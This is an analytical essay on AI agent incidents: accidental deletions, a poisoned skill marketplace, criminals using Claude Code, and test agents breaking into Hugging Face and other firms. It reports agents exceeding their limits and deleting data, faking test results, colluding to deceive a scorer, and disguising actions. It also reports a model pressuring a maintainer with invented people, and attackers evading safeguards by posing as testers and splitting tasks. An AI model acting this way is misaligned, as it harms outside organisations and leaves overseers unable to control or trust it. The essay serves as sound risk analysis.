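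An accident can also hurt somebody who never deployed an agent. In August, *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* (Bonk, 2026) described how an agent had apparently removed a person from a waiting list. ClawBeat's *Security leaders must prepare for likely threats, not sensationalized agentic attacks* (2026) adds that the agent had a simple booking to make and exploited an ordinary flaw in the gym's software. The accident depended on the agent's freedom to deal with an outside service unsupervised. Again, a single user was enough, though with more users, more agents would come across the many other websites with such flaws.

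The most damaging of the well-known cases involved Cursor, a programming agent, rather than OpenClaw. In April 2026, PocketOS, a small company whose software runs bookings and payments for car rental firms, was using Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to the founder's account in Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the agent deleted the company's live database and its attached backups in nine seconds, with a single request to Railway, the hosting provider.

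The agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when its login details failed to match. It searched local files and found an access token, a kind of digital key, that worked on the live system. It then deleted a storage volume to fix the problem. Railway did not ask for confirmation, and PocketOS had not realised that the token allowed the deletion, according to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”*. Crane also published the agent's written statement that it had broken its safety rules. The Verge rightly treats such details with caution, because a model can invent an explanation of its behaviour afterwards.

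Accounts differ on how much PocketOS lost. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) reports a 30-hour outage and a recovery two days later, but also quotes Crane as saying that three months of reservations were gone. Crane probably said this before Railway recovered the data. Particle.news' *AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* reports that Railway has since added a delay before deletions.

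The PocketOS accident shows that a deployer can be permissive without knowing it. Crane's company had cautiously assigned the agent to a test copy, but had left a powerful key where the agent could find it. The accident again did not require wider adoption, although adoption had some effect on the damage. The car rental firms that relied on PocketOS lost access to their bookings whether or not they used agents themselves. Having many customers share one provider can also help, because Railway's delay now protects all of them.

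### Cyera's 188 cases

The largest collection of such accidents comes from Cyera, a data security company with an interest in showing that they are common. In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) gathered 7,246 public records from September 2023 to May 2026. Their sources included incident databases, safety research, the security press and online forums. They used Claude to clean the records, pick out relevant cases and group them, then reviewed the results by hand. This left 344 verified cases that mattered to businesses. In 188 of them, an organisation was directly harmed without an outside attacker.

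The collection is good evidence that many kinds of accidents have happened, but its totals are rough. The three published categories contain 59, 22 and 137 incidents, which add up to 218, not 188 or 344. Some entries are complaints that individual users posted in Claude Code's GitHub repository, and others concern stranded robotaxis, which most people would not call agents in the sense used here. Halamish and Tokarev also believe that most leaks and permission failures never become public.

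Deletion was the most common type of real-world damage, accounting for 65 of the 137 cases. The researchers attribute most of these to coding agents working without a confirmation step. Another 30 cases involved disrupted services, and 23 involved hidden errors such as invented records or faked test results. In the remaining 19, users lost money. Agents stuck in loops ran up bills of $47,000 in three incidents, and some OpenClaw users with a $200 monthly subscription used $1,000 to $5,000 worth of computing a day.

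These accidents were usually possible because an agent could delete, publish or spend money without confirmation. Few seem to have depended on other people using agents. The main exceptions are accidents at a provider that others rely on. In one case, an agent at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider, deleted and rebuilt part of a live environment, and a cost-analysis service went down for about 13 hours.

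### The first accident and the yearly losses

Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases between January and November 2025, followed by a sharp rise from December. If those 27 are among the 188, at most 161 fall in the six months from December to May, so the monthly number may have risen from about 2.5 to as many as 27. Halamish and Tokarev connect the rise with the spread of coding agents and OpenClaw, which is plausible. But the number of reported accidents depends on how many people use agents, how often each user has an accident and how many accidents become public. Yue's post about the inbox had close to 10 million views, according to Fortune (2026), while few people would have noticed an unknown hobbyist's deleted emails.

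A few permissive users are enough for the first accident. Yearly losses, however, equal the number of users times the average number of accidents per user that year times the average loss per accident. Suppose a new agent starts with 20,000 enthusiasts, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious accident per month. They will have two accidents a month on average, and the first will probably come within weeks. A year later, a million ordinary users have joined, each ten times less likely to have an accident. They will average ten accidents a month, five times as many as the enthusiasts. Accidents can therefore become more common even as agents become much safer per user.

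The accident rate per user is hard to estimate because nobody has a good count of users. A survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and the company Token Security comes closer by asking organisations directly. According to Claw Times, 65% had at least one security incident caused by agents in the previous year, and 35% of cases involved financial losses. If this is roughly right, the 188 public cases are a tiny fraction of the total. But "incident" can cover anything from a misplaced file to a deleted database, so the survey is a poor basis for estimating losses.

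These harms were all small compared with the AI disasters people usually worry about. Yue lost some emails, PocketOS got its data back within days and a gym member lost a place in a queue. The damage was limited to what the agent could access, and operators of power grids or payment systems have far more reason than a hobbyist to restrict that access. A great many accidents like these would add up to a considerable expense, but not a catastrophe.

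That objection is right about the accidents so far, but it holds only if careful operators stay careful. The same mistake can be trivial or serious depending on what the agent is connected to. At PocketOS and AWS, agents tried to fix a technical problem by deleting something, and AWS is one of the world's most experienced operators of computer systems. If competition pushes the operators of critical systems to grant similar permissions, one accident could cause much larger losses. The accidents among OpenClaw users don't help much in estimating how likely that is, since hobbyists rarely have access to anything critical.

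### A poisoned marketplace

OpenClaw users can extend the agent with "skills", which are packages of instructions, sometimes with code, for a particular task. Most come from ClawHub, a public marketplace. The company Koi Security began auditing ClawHub in late January 2026 and revealed a coordinated campaign of malicious skills on 1 February. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that by 5 February the security team Antiy CERT had attributed at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677 of them. The skills installed software that collected passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallet data.

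Later audits found fewer malicious skills. *Technical Report* (2026), a study of the skill marketplaces, confirmed 76 by hand, counting re-uploaded copies separately. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) examined the 66,157 skills available on 20 April. Automated analysis flagged 2,473 as suspicious, and further testing and manual review confirmed that 627 of these, just under 1% of the marketplace, were malicious. The totals differ because the audits took place at different times and required different levels of proof. The audits also found that malicious publishers upload skills in bulk, so the number of malicious skills is a poor guide to the number of attackers. CyberDesserts cites a finding by the security company Snyk that 36% of skills carried a risk of prompt injection, in which an agent treats text it reads as a command. That figure measures a weakness that someone could exploit,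 so it isn't comparable to the 1% of skills that were deliberately malicious.

The theft was possible because OpenClaw ran skills with the agent's full privileges. The attack also needed many users to be worthwhile. A thief who puts malicious skills in a marketplace earns roughly the number of installations multiplied by the chance that each one yields something and the average value of a successful theft. Few thieves would bother for ten users, but with tens of thousands a campaign can be profitable even if most installations yield nothing, especially since publishing a skill required only a short file and an account more than a week old.

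Adoption therefore affected both when the attack began and how much damage it did. The adoption that mattered was within one community of enthusiasts, and within days it was high enough to attract thieves. The campaign would have begun just as early if the typical firm had ignored agents altogether, so yearly growth in business adoption is a poor guide to the timing of such attacks, and the number of installations of one popular tool is a better one.

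The number of people the thieves robbed is unknown, and download counts are little help in estimating it because the attackers inflated them. MITRE describes a demonstration in which a researcher's poisoned skill passed 4,000 downloads within an hour, partly by exploiting weaknesses that made it look trustworthy.

A central marketplace gives defenders a place to act against malicious skills. *From Instructions to Exploits* reports that only 23 of the 627 malicious skills were still identifiable in the registry on 15 July, all labelled as malicious or suspicious. Everything from the two most prolific publishers was gone. Removing a skill stops new installations, but it does not undo the theft of a password or necessarily clean a computer that has already installed the skill.

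### When an attack could spread between agents

A self-spreading attack would not need a marketplace, because each compromised agent would pass it on to others. Whether it grows or dies out depends on three quantities:

- c is the number of other agents that a compromised agent contacts before somebody stops it.
- q is the chance that one contact compromises an agent that is vulnerable.
- s is the share of agents that are vulnerable.

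Each compromised agent then compromises c × q × s others on average. The attack keeps growing, at least at first, if

c × q × s > 1

The vulnerable share therefore has to exceed 1/(c × q). If each compromised agent contacts 20 others and q is 0.1, more than 50% of agents must be vulnerable. If it contacts 200 others, the threshold falls to 5%. A population of agents can become unsafe when its agents contact more others, even if each agent is as secure as before.

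An attack spreads much further above the threshold than below it. Suppose a quarter of agents are vulnerable. With 20 contacts, each compromised agent compromises half an agent on average, so an attack that begins with 100 agents will reach about 200 in total before dying out. With 200 contacts, each compromises five others on average, so the same 100 agents would lead to 500 more, then 2,500, then 12,500, until the attack began to run out of vulnerable agents or people intervened. Faster detection reduces c, because an agent whose owner shuts it down in half the time makes about half as many contacts.

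The condition does not include the total number of agents, so ten thousand agents that constantly exchange messages could be above the threshold while a hundred million isolated agents are below it. Wider adoption matters indirectly, because each agent has more agents to contact and an attack can spread to more of them. If most agents share the same software, a single flaw can also make s very high.

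The simple condition assumes that all agents have about the same number of contacts, so it can be badly wrong if a few permissive users give their agents many more. Suppose that 99 agents out of 100 have 10 contacts each and one has 1,010, so that the average is still 20. If the busy agent also receives far more contacts than the others, it is the most likely to be compromised and can pass the attack to the most agents. The standard correction in epidemiology replaces the average number of contacts, c, with the average of the squared number of contacts divided by c, which here is 515. With q at 0.1, this one agent lowers the share of agents that must be vulnerable for the attack to spread from 50% to about 2%.

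OpenClaw agents could meet on Moltbook, a social network for agents that opened on 27 January and soon had thousands of them posting and replying to one another. Censys notes that observers saw some trying to manipulate or deceive others, although it was unclear how much of this was a performance. Nobody has published estimates of c, q and s for these agents, so we cannot tell how close they were to the threshold.

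It is uncertain whether an attack has spread from agent to agent outside a laboratory. None of the four OpenClaw cases that MITRE investigated in February spread this way. In each, an outsider reached the agent through an exposed control page, a poisoned skill or a malicious web page. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) counted 470 reports of security flaws in the software between 31 January and 15 April, of which 28 concerned the distribution of plugins and skills and only one concerned communication between agents. These reports describe flaws rather than attacks, and the researchers who found them may have paid less attention to communication between agents. Victims could also mistake an attack that passed quietly between agents for a series of unrelated thefts.

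## Misuse in the 2025 intrusion campaigns run with Claude Code

Anthropic reported two campaigns in 2025 in which attackers used Claude Code to break into networks. In one, a single criminal stole data from organisations and demanded money to keep it private. In the other, a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state spied on companies and government agencies. The thieves who filled OpenClaw's marketplace with malicious skills needed many agent users to rob, but the victim of a network intrusion need not use AI at all. Such intrusions can happen before ordinary firms adopt agents, so the first occurrence of this kind of misuse is tail-driven. The total harm also depends on how many organisations are exposed and how well they defend themselves.

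### One criminal and at least 17 organisations

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) attributes the extortion campaign to one person. Claude Code searched for vulnerable systems, helped the criminal get into networks and sorted the stolen data. It also estimated how much each victim might pay and drafted the ransom notes. The demands mostly ranged from $75,000 to $500,000. The criminal had told Claude that the work was authorised security testing.

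The campaign potentially affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The Japan Times (2025) reported the same figure without the word "potentially". Anthropic did not publish how many breaches were confirmed or how many victims paid.

Anthropic also gave no figure for the agent's share of the work. Jacob Klein, who leads its threat intelligence team, said in an interview quoted by OODA Loop that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end". Three months later, Anthropic said that humans were still very much in the loop in the same campaign. Both descriptions could be true if Claude took part in every stage under the criminal's direction, but the first suggests much more autonomy.

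Anthropic did not explain how it discovered the campaign. It banned the criminal's accounts, but too late to prevent the first thefts. It began developing an automated filter for this type of activity only after the ban.

### Espionage with little human involvement

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September. The attackers targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions but did not say how many people took part in the operation.

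The operators chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as the move from exploration to attack and the choice of data to take. Claude did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work between these steps. In one example from the report, the agent spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings. The person's share of the time would then be about 1% to 14%, although the person made the most important decision.

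The operators claimed to be employees of security firms doing defensive tests, and split the attack into tasks that each looked harmless. This worked until the sustained activity triggered Anthropic's detection systems. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it found them and notified affected organisations and the authorities.

The agent also reported some passwords that did not work and sometimes presented public information as a secret discovery, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic considered these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

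### Criticism of the evidence

Security researchers criticised the November report because it contained no indicators of compromise. These are technical traces, such as internet addresses, that let other defenders check a report's claims and look for the same intruder. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, told Ars Technica that it was hard to believe attackers could get so much more cooperation from the models than everyone else does. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the story, since its report ends by recommending Claude for cyber defence.

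Anthropic first wrote in its public summary that the attack made thousands of requests per second. It soon corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second. The correction did not answer the main criticism, although the organisations and authorities that Anthropic had notified could have contradicted its account. Its next major report, in September 2026, did include indicators of compromise for several groups.

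The 80–90% figure is uncertain because Anthropic inferred it from the speed and volume of requests, and outsiders cannot check it. Even if the agent did only half of the work, this risk would still depend on a few permissive users rather than wide adoption, because a small group ran the campaign and its victims did not have to use agents to become targets.

### Why the attackers did not need typical firms to adopt agents

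When Anthropic disclosed the espionage campaign, only about 10% of US businesses told the Census Bureau that they used AI to produce goods or services, and presumably fewer used agents. The two campaigns could have gone ahead in much the same way even if no US business had used agents, because the attackers looked for ordinary weaknesses in networks and passwords.

This misuse depends indirectly on adoption, because customers' payments help fund the development of capable models. If no business had wanted Claude Code, Anthropic might not have built it. But the top 1% of businesses provide most of that money, so a few eager customers could fund a model that criminals misuse, even if most firms ignore it.

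### Cases from 2026

*AI Hacking Incidents*, a public database of published cases, lists 80 attacks involving AI in 2025 and 177 in 2026 up to 17 November. AI carried out attack work, rather than only assisting a person, in 13 of the 2025 cases and 79 of the 2026 cases, a sixfold increase. The share of US businesses using AI rose by a factor of only about 1.4 between November 2025 and October 2026. This is weak evidence that misuse is growing faster than adoption by typical firms, because the database counts only attacks that somebody noticed and wrote up. Of its 289 cases since 2023, 201 were each reported by only one independent publisher.

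Many of the main cases again involved small groups or individuals. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes Chinese-speaking operators who targeted roughly 50 organisations. Their agents found more than a dozen possible new flaws in network equipment in one month. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* credits this work to two undergraduates, but Anthropic identified the students only as two members of a larger group. In another case, Russian-speaking spies targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe.

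Less skilled people could also do considerable damage. *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes a beginner who used Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents to breach 14 companies. This may be partly because free software now reproduces much of the set-up that the 2025 espionage group had to build. But some reports about lone attackers are disputed. OECD's *AI Chatbots Used to Breach Mexican Government Data* (2026) lists a theft by one hacker using Claude as a real incident, although the Mexican authorities denied it.

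In November 2026, Google reported what its analysts believe is the first attack that ran from start to finish without human involvement. According to *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026), the attackers' agents worked out which flaws newly published software fixes repaired, then attacked sites that had not yet installed the fixes. The targets included French media, entertainment and education websites. A year earlier, Anthropic had regarded unreliable results as an obstacle to this kind of attack.

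These cases began in the same way as the 2025 ones, but some show how other firms' choices can increase the harm. An affiliate of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective, broke into one software provider and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers, with agents doing nearly all the work. The total harm is mixed because one attacker was enough to start it, but the number of victims depended on how many firms shared a supplier, not on how many of them used AI.

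Lower costs can also increase the number of victims. Shao (2026), in *Anthropic report says AI agents could make more companies worth hacking*, raises this possibility. An attack is worth the effort when

chance of success × expected payoff > cost of the attack

Suppose one attempt in ten succeeds. If each attempt costs $10,000, only victims who would yield more than $100,000 are worth attacking. If an agent lowers the cost to $500, the minimum falls to $5,000 and many small businesses become worthwhile targets, so total harm can rise even if the number of criminals stays the same.

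### Who was permissive

An attacker who deploys an agent to rob a hospital has no reason to supervise it for the hospital's benefit, so calling the attacker permissive explains little. It is more useful to ask who gave the attacker access to a capable model.

Anthropic was the provider in the two 2025 campaigns. Its safeguards were not obviously weak for the time, since it had trained Claude to refuse harmful requests and it monitored accounts. The attackers got past these safeguards by lying. A provider can still withdraw access after it discovers misuse. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its cybersecurity rules.

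Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can cut off an attacker who runs a copy on their own computer. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, recovered a session from May 2026 in which an attacker directed an agent based on a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models. The fully automated attack that Google reported combined leading models with others that the attackers hosted themselves, so bans by the leading providers would have removed only some of the models.

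The permissive party may also be another customer. Anthropic describes a hacktivist who ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model. ShinyHunters affiliates used a victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The victim paid for the computing, and the activity appeared under its name. Wide adoption makes this kind of misuse easier, because every firm that connects its software to a model has a key that somebody could steal.

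Attackers can use the source of access with the weakest controls, so one provider's strict controls offer limited protection if a permissive provider has a model that is nearly as good. This resembles Hirshleifer's weakest-link rule. The unilateralist's curse applies to developers deciding whether to release a dangerous model.

Strict controls on the most capable models may still delay misuse. Apart from one case of illicit copying, Anthropic found no misuse of its Fable or Mythos models in the operations it described in September 2026. Criminals might have found the cheaper models good enough. However, one group tried more than a dozen ways to get a Claude model before its release and failed every time, so at least some attackers wanted models they could not get.

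### Many more known flaws, but few exploited ones

Capability is probably not the only limit on attacks, since attackers exploit only a small share of known software flaws. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 published flaws in 2026 by 13 November, while another tracker had counted 97,664. The total for all of 2025 was 48,150. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to searches with AI, but the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

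If the share of flaws exploited was 1.4% in both years, the number exploited still roughly doubled, from about 670 to about 1,400. Other counts show a smaller increase. Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, reports that published flaws rose by 105% in a year, while additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws rose by 37%. On those figures, the exploited share fell by about a third.

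The percentage is also a rough measure. Zero Day Clock, a public tracker of flaws and attacks, does not calculate such a percentage, partly because more organisations may now register flaws, which would raise the total for reasons unrelated to attacks. Attackers have also had little time to use flaws published in recent weeks, so some that look unused may still be used later.

Most newly found flaws have not led to known attacks. Microsoft's October release had 1,415 security advisories, and attackers had already exploited only one of the flaws, according to Hinton. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reported a similarly low figure for flaws found with AI. The Next Web reports that VulnCheck, based on its data for the first half of the year, called AI-assisted discovery "overhyped relative to the evidence available today".

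Limits other than the ability to find flaws could explain this. An attacker needs a method that works reliably, a victim who runs the affected software and has not patched it, and a way to profit without getting caught. Many flaws are not worth exploiting. Criminals also already had other ways in. Most of the ShinyHunters intrusions began with stolen login details, so another thousand software flaws would have made little difference.

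Mistakes by attackers are another limit. In May 2026, Google reported the first case of criminals using AI to develop an attack on a previously unknown flaw. The criminals had planned to use the attack widely, but SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that errors in their implementation probably interfered with that plan. When the makers of the programming language PHP fixed two flaws in October, hundreds of supposed attack programs appeared within days, but most did not work.

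The average may also hide change among the most serious attacks. In August 2026, Google counted 22 exploited zero-days (flaws that attackers use before the software's maker knows of them), up from a monthly average of eight in 2025 and 11 earlier in 2026. One month could be an outlier, but Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of exploitation as well as discovery. Zero-days make up so few of the 100,000 flaws that their number could double again without noticeably changing the overall share.

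### How wider adoption can reduce the harm

Much of the increase in published flaws comes from researchers and software companies using AI to find weaknesses in code so that its developers can fix them. Talos, Cisco's security research unit, expects the surge to level off once AI has worked through old code. deSouza (2026), in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, expects software to become harder to attack than ever, but warns of a dangerous period first.

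Finding a flaw follows something like the best-shot rule, since one capable defender who finds it first can help everyone who uses the software. In the May case, Google reported the flaw to the software's maker, which patched it. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* suggests that this may have prevented a large attack. The criminals also made errors, so it is hard to know how much credit Google deserves.

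However, a patch protects only those who install it, and the fully automated attack in November depended on the delay between a patch's release and its installation. Suppose that 100,000 firms use a flawed program and attackers are ready to exploit it five days after the patch is released. Firms that use AI for defence install the patch in two days, while the others take a month. If a quarter of firms use AI this way, 75,000 are still vulnerable when the attacks begin, compared with 10,000 if 90% do.

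Wider defensive adoption reduces the possible damage by almost 90% in this example, but it may not delay the first theft, because an attacker needs only one of the remaining 10,000 firms. Defensive adoption is therefore better at limiting the total harm from misuse than at delaying its start.

Not all adoption helps defenders. A shop that starts using a chatbot for marketing gains no protection, and an exposed API key may even help attackers. Defenders also lag behind attackers in adopting AI. In ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, assumes that all attackers now use AI in some way. About three-quarters of US businesses, however, report no recent use of it for any purpose.

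The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) treats risk as the product of threat, vulnerability and consequence. If agents triple the threat and each successful attack does the same damage, defences have to cut vulnerability to a third to keep risk at the same level. The Federation recommends delaying broad access to capabilities that favour attackers while strengthening the use of AI in defence. Such a delay helps most if defenders get the new models first and repair their systems before attackers obtain something similar. It helps much less once somebody publishes the weights of a comparable model.

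## Uncontrolled agents in the break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on its own computers broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. Nobody directed this intrusion, unlike the earlier ones that criminals and spies ran with Claude Code. The agents count as uncontrolled because they exceeded the limits OpenAI had set, and OpenAI did not promptly notice or stop them. One company's internal test was enough to cause the break-in, so the first occurrence of this kind of harm is tail-driven. However, the permissive deployer was a leading laboratory rather than a careless hobbyist or small firm.

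### How a test led to an attack

Two detailed accounts of the agents' behaviour appeared on 26 August. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed the attack for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's explanation.

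From 7 July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit weaknesses in software. Each task names a weakness in a program, and the agent has to use it to retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. OpenAI intended to keep the agents isolated from one another and from the internet. About 95% of the agents that took part in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

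Some of the tasks were probably impossible. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents later discussed with one another. On 8 July, an agent stuck on an impossible task left a request for help in an internal service that all the agents could reach. Other agents found it and replied. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used this improvised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files.

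Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it. But they had also read the paper describing ExploitGym and expected an automatic scorer to check how they had obtained each flag. They began looking for ways to deceive the scorer, and some searched Hugging Face for records of other ExploitGym runs that might show how it worked. Wijk and colleagues conclude from the agents' written reasoning that deceiving the scorer was a more important motive than stealing answers. OpenAI's version of the scorer never made the check, so the agents could have scored full marks without the attack, using the flags they already had.

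On 11 July, one agent found a way to read private data on Hugging Face's servers. The share of active agents taking part in the attack then rose from about 20% to over 90%, and about 700 joined. A few assigned jobs to the others. Many recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task but expected it to help the group. One agent hesitated over the lack of permission, then continued when another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A few agents refused to take part.

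The shared board made it easy for this to spread, because a single message could reach every agent on it. All of this happened among one deployer's agents.

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also gained access to 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's systems. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or its products. Most of the agents stopped running on 12 July, for reasons the investigators could not establish, and Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the break-in until 20 July.

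### Limits of the investigation

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and looked almost entirely at events from 7 to 13 July. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the agents' earlier misbehaviour in training, their later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems and the quality of the company's safeguards. It also excluded the question of whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, though an answer would have been especially useful for forecasting. OpenAI is the main source on most of these points.

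The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that carried out the attack. They caught it making errors and uncritically adopting the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing. They did not catch it lying, but doubt they would have noticed if it had. In about 7% of the transcripts, the agents had disguised some of their actions. The disguises the investigators found were small and obvious tests, but better ones would have been harder to find.

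OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, and the investigators could not question the main model. Wijk and colleagues took no payment, though they used about $400,000 in free computing credits. They acknowledge that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this influenced some decisions about wording and redactions.

The figures for agents and messages are fairly reliable, because the investigators traced a random sample of messages back to the transcripts and estimated that they had records of just over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The account of motives is less certain, because it depends more on which passages GPT-5.6 Sol selected and how it summarised them. The risk's classification as tail-driven or not doesn't depend on those motives, since nobody disputes who deployed the agents or that the deployment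 was an internal test.

### How a leading laboratory became a permissive deployer

OpenAI gave these agents much more freedom than it gives its customers' agents. It switched off the filters that normally block hacking, because the test was meant to measure the most the models could do. It also did not run the monitoring system that reads agents' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Many of the agents ran for days, whereas in January only one turn in 1,000 in Claude Code lasted longer than about 45 minutes.

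OpenAI later tested how much its usual safeguards would have helped. The instructions and software around ChatGPT could make the models over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the test. Its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. These estimates may be too favourable, since OpenAI has an interest in showing its products are safe and had improved its monitoring with the incident in mind. Still, they suggest that the same model can be far more dangerous inside a laboratory than when customers use it.

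OpenAI also missed warnings. Axios reports that in late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and that on 27 June a security tool flagged suspicious activity, but the staff on call let the evaluation continue. When OpenAI first disclosed the incident in July, it described its test environment as highly isolated. Like PocketOS, the small company whose agent deleted its database, OpenAI was more permissive than it realised.

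Training may have made the problem worse. OpenAI found that during one training run that contributed to the internal model, agents increasingly probed off-limits systems, and some received rewards for succeeding this way. A laboratory can therefore create a tendency to break rules and then run the model before anyone else can examine it.

The break-in did not require other businesses to use agents. OpenAI could have run the same test even if its customers had used only chatbots, and Hugging Face could have become a target without deploying an agent. The size of the loss depended more on people outside the two companies. The agents used working login details that Hugging Face users had left exposed online, and an attack on a platform with many users can harm more people than an attack on an isolated company.

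More deployers may soon be able to cause such an incident. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable abilities soon. Few organisations could afford to run tens of thousands of agents at once, but fewer agents might be enough as models improve.

### Similar incidents in other tests

Later in July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered that agents in one of its own tests were targeting real people and organisations. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), it ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models, and agents took 19 unsanctioned actions across ten of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

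In the worst incident, Mythos 5 proposed a malicious code change to a public open-source project, then invented people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. One agent also left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents reused accounts it had created.

AISI's agents did not have to escape, because the institute had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the filters against hacking, as was common in such tests. Its staff stopped the runs within an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier. A public body devoted to AI safety can thus be a permissive deployer too, because measuring a model's full abilities requires removing some of its restrictions.

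AISI could not say for certain when the agents understood that their actions were real, and the results of its early analysis were mixed. But when someone publicly questioned the malicious change, Mythos 5 altered its earlier activity to make it look innocent and considered continuing under a new name. This is hard to explain as a simple misunderstanding, although an agent that believed it was in an exercise might have done the same.

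Claude and Gemini also breached outside organisations during tests, as reported. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) confirmed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. All three incidents involved Irregular, a company that runs hacking tests for AI laboratories. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular meant that they did.

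The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real in all four runs that affected one company, but never stopped for that reason. Mythos 5 considered that possibility but wrongly concluded that it was still in a simulation, and published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. A newer research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real. That might reflect better training, though Anthropic rightly warns against inferring much from three cases.

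Google confirmed on 18 September that Gemini had broken into three companies' systems in May. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) quotes Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, as saying that the company had contacted those affected. These break-ins, too, happened during Irregular's tests. The exercise used a fictional company with the same name as a real one, and Gemini stopped once it recognised that its targets were real.

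A laboratory is one deployer, but it can run agents so often that rare failures become likely. Anthropic found its three incidents among 141,006 test runs, or about one per 47,000. If each run had an independent one in 50,000 chance of causing an incident, a hobbyist who did 100 runs a year would have a 0.2% chance of causing at least one that year, while a laboratory that did 141,000 would have a 94% chance. It would take about 1,400 such hobbyists to match the laboratory's risk. Runs that share a faulty set-up are not independent, so 94% is probably too high, but counting deployers alone would still badly understate how much of the risk comes from laboratories.

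### Disagreement over what the incidents mean

Constantin argues in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (2026) that the incidents at Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI during Irregular's tests were largely one problem at one supplier. On this view, the incidents are better evidence of how laboratories manage contractors than of models escaping human control. Irregular likewise denied any "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action", according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026).

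This is a fair reading of the Irregular cases, but it does not explain the others. EDRM (2026), a legal technology organisation, notes that the Hugging Face break-in did not involve Irregular. AISI also ran its test in its own research environment. And if one contractor's mistake can expose outsiders to several laboratories' models, that is further evidence that the risk does not depend on wide adoption.

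The instructions in the Hugging Face case allowed agents to use only one specified weakness, and many agents described the wider attack as unauthorised before joining it. The case therefore fits poorly with another objection, that the agents were only doing what they had been told, since all of these tests asked them to hack something. Anthropic makes a version of this argument when it calls its own incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, meaning that the models were still pursuing the goals they had been given. This seems mostly right for Claude's early mistakes, but less so once a model had recognised that it was attacking a real company.

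Some early sceptics doubted OpenAI's account. In the title of a commentary discussed by Willison (2026), Martin Alderson asked whether the incident was "a very bad marketing stunt". Outsiders had little evidence in July, but independent investigators have since examined the transcripts. By late August OpenAI had also put its largest planned training run on hold, which would be an expensive step to take for publicity.

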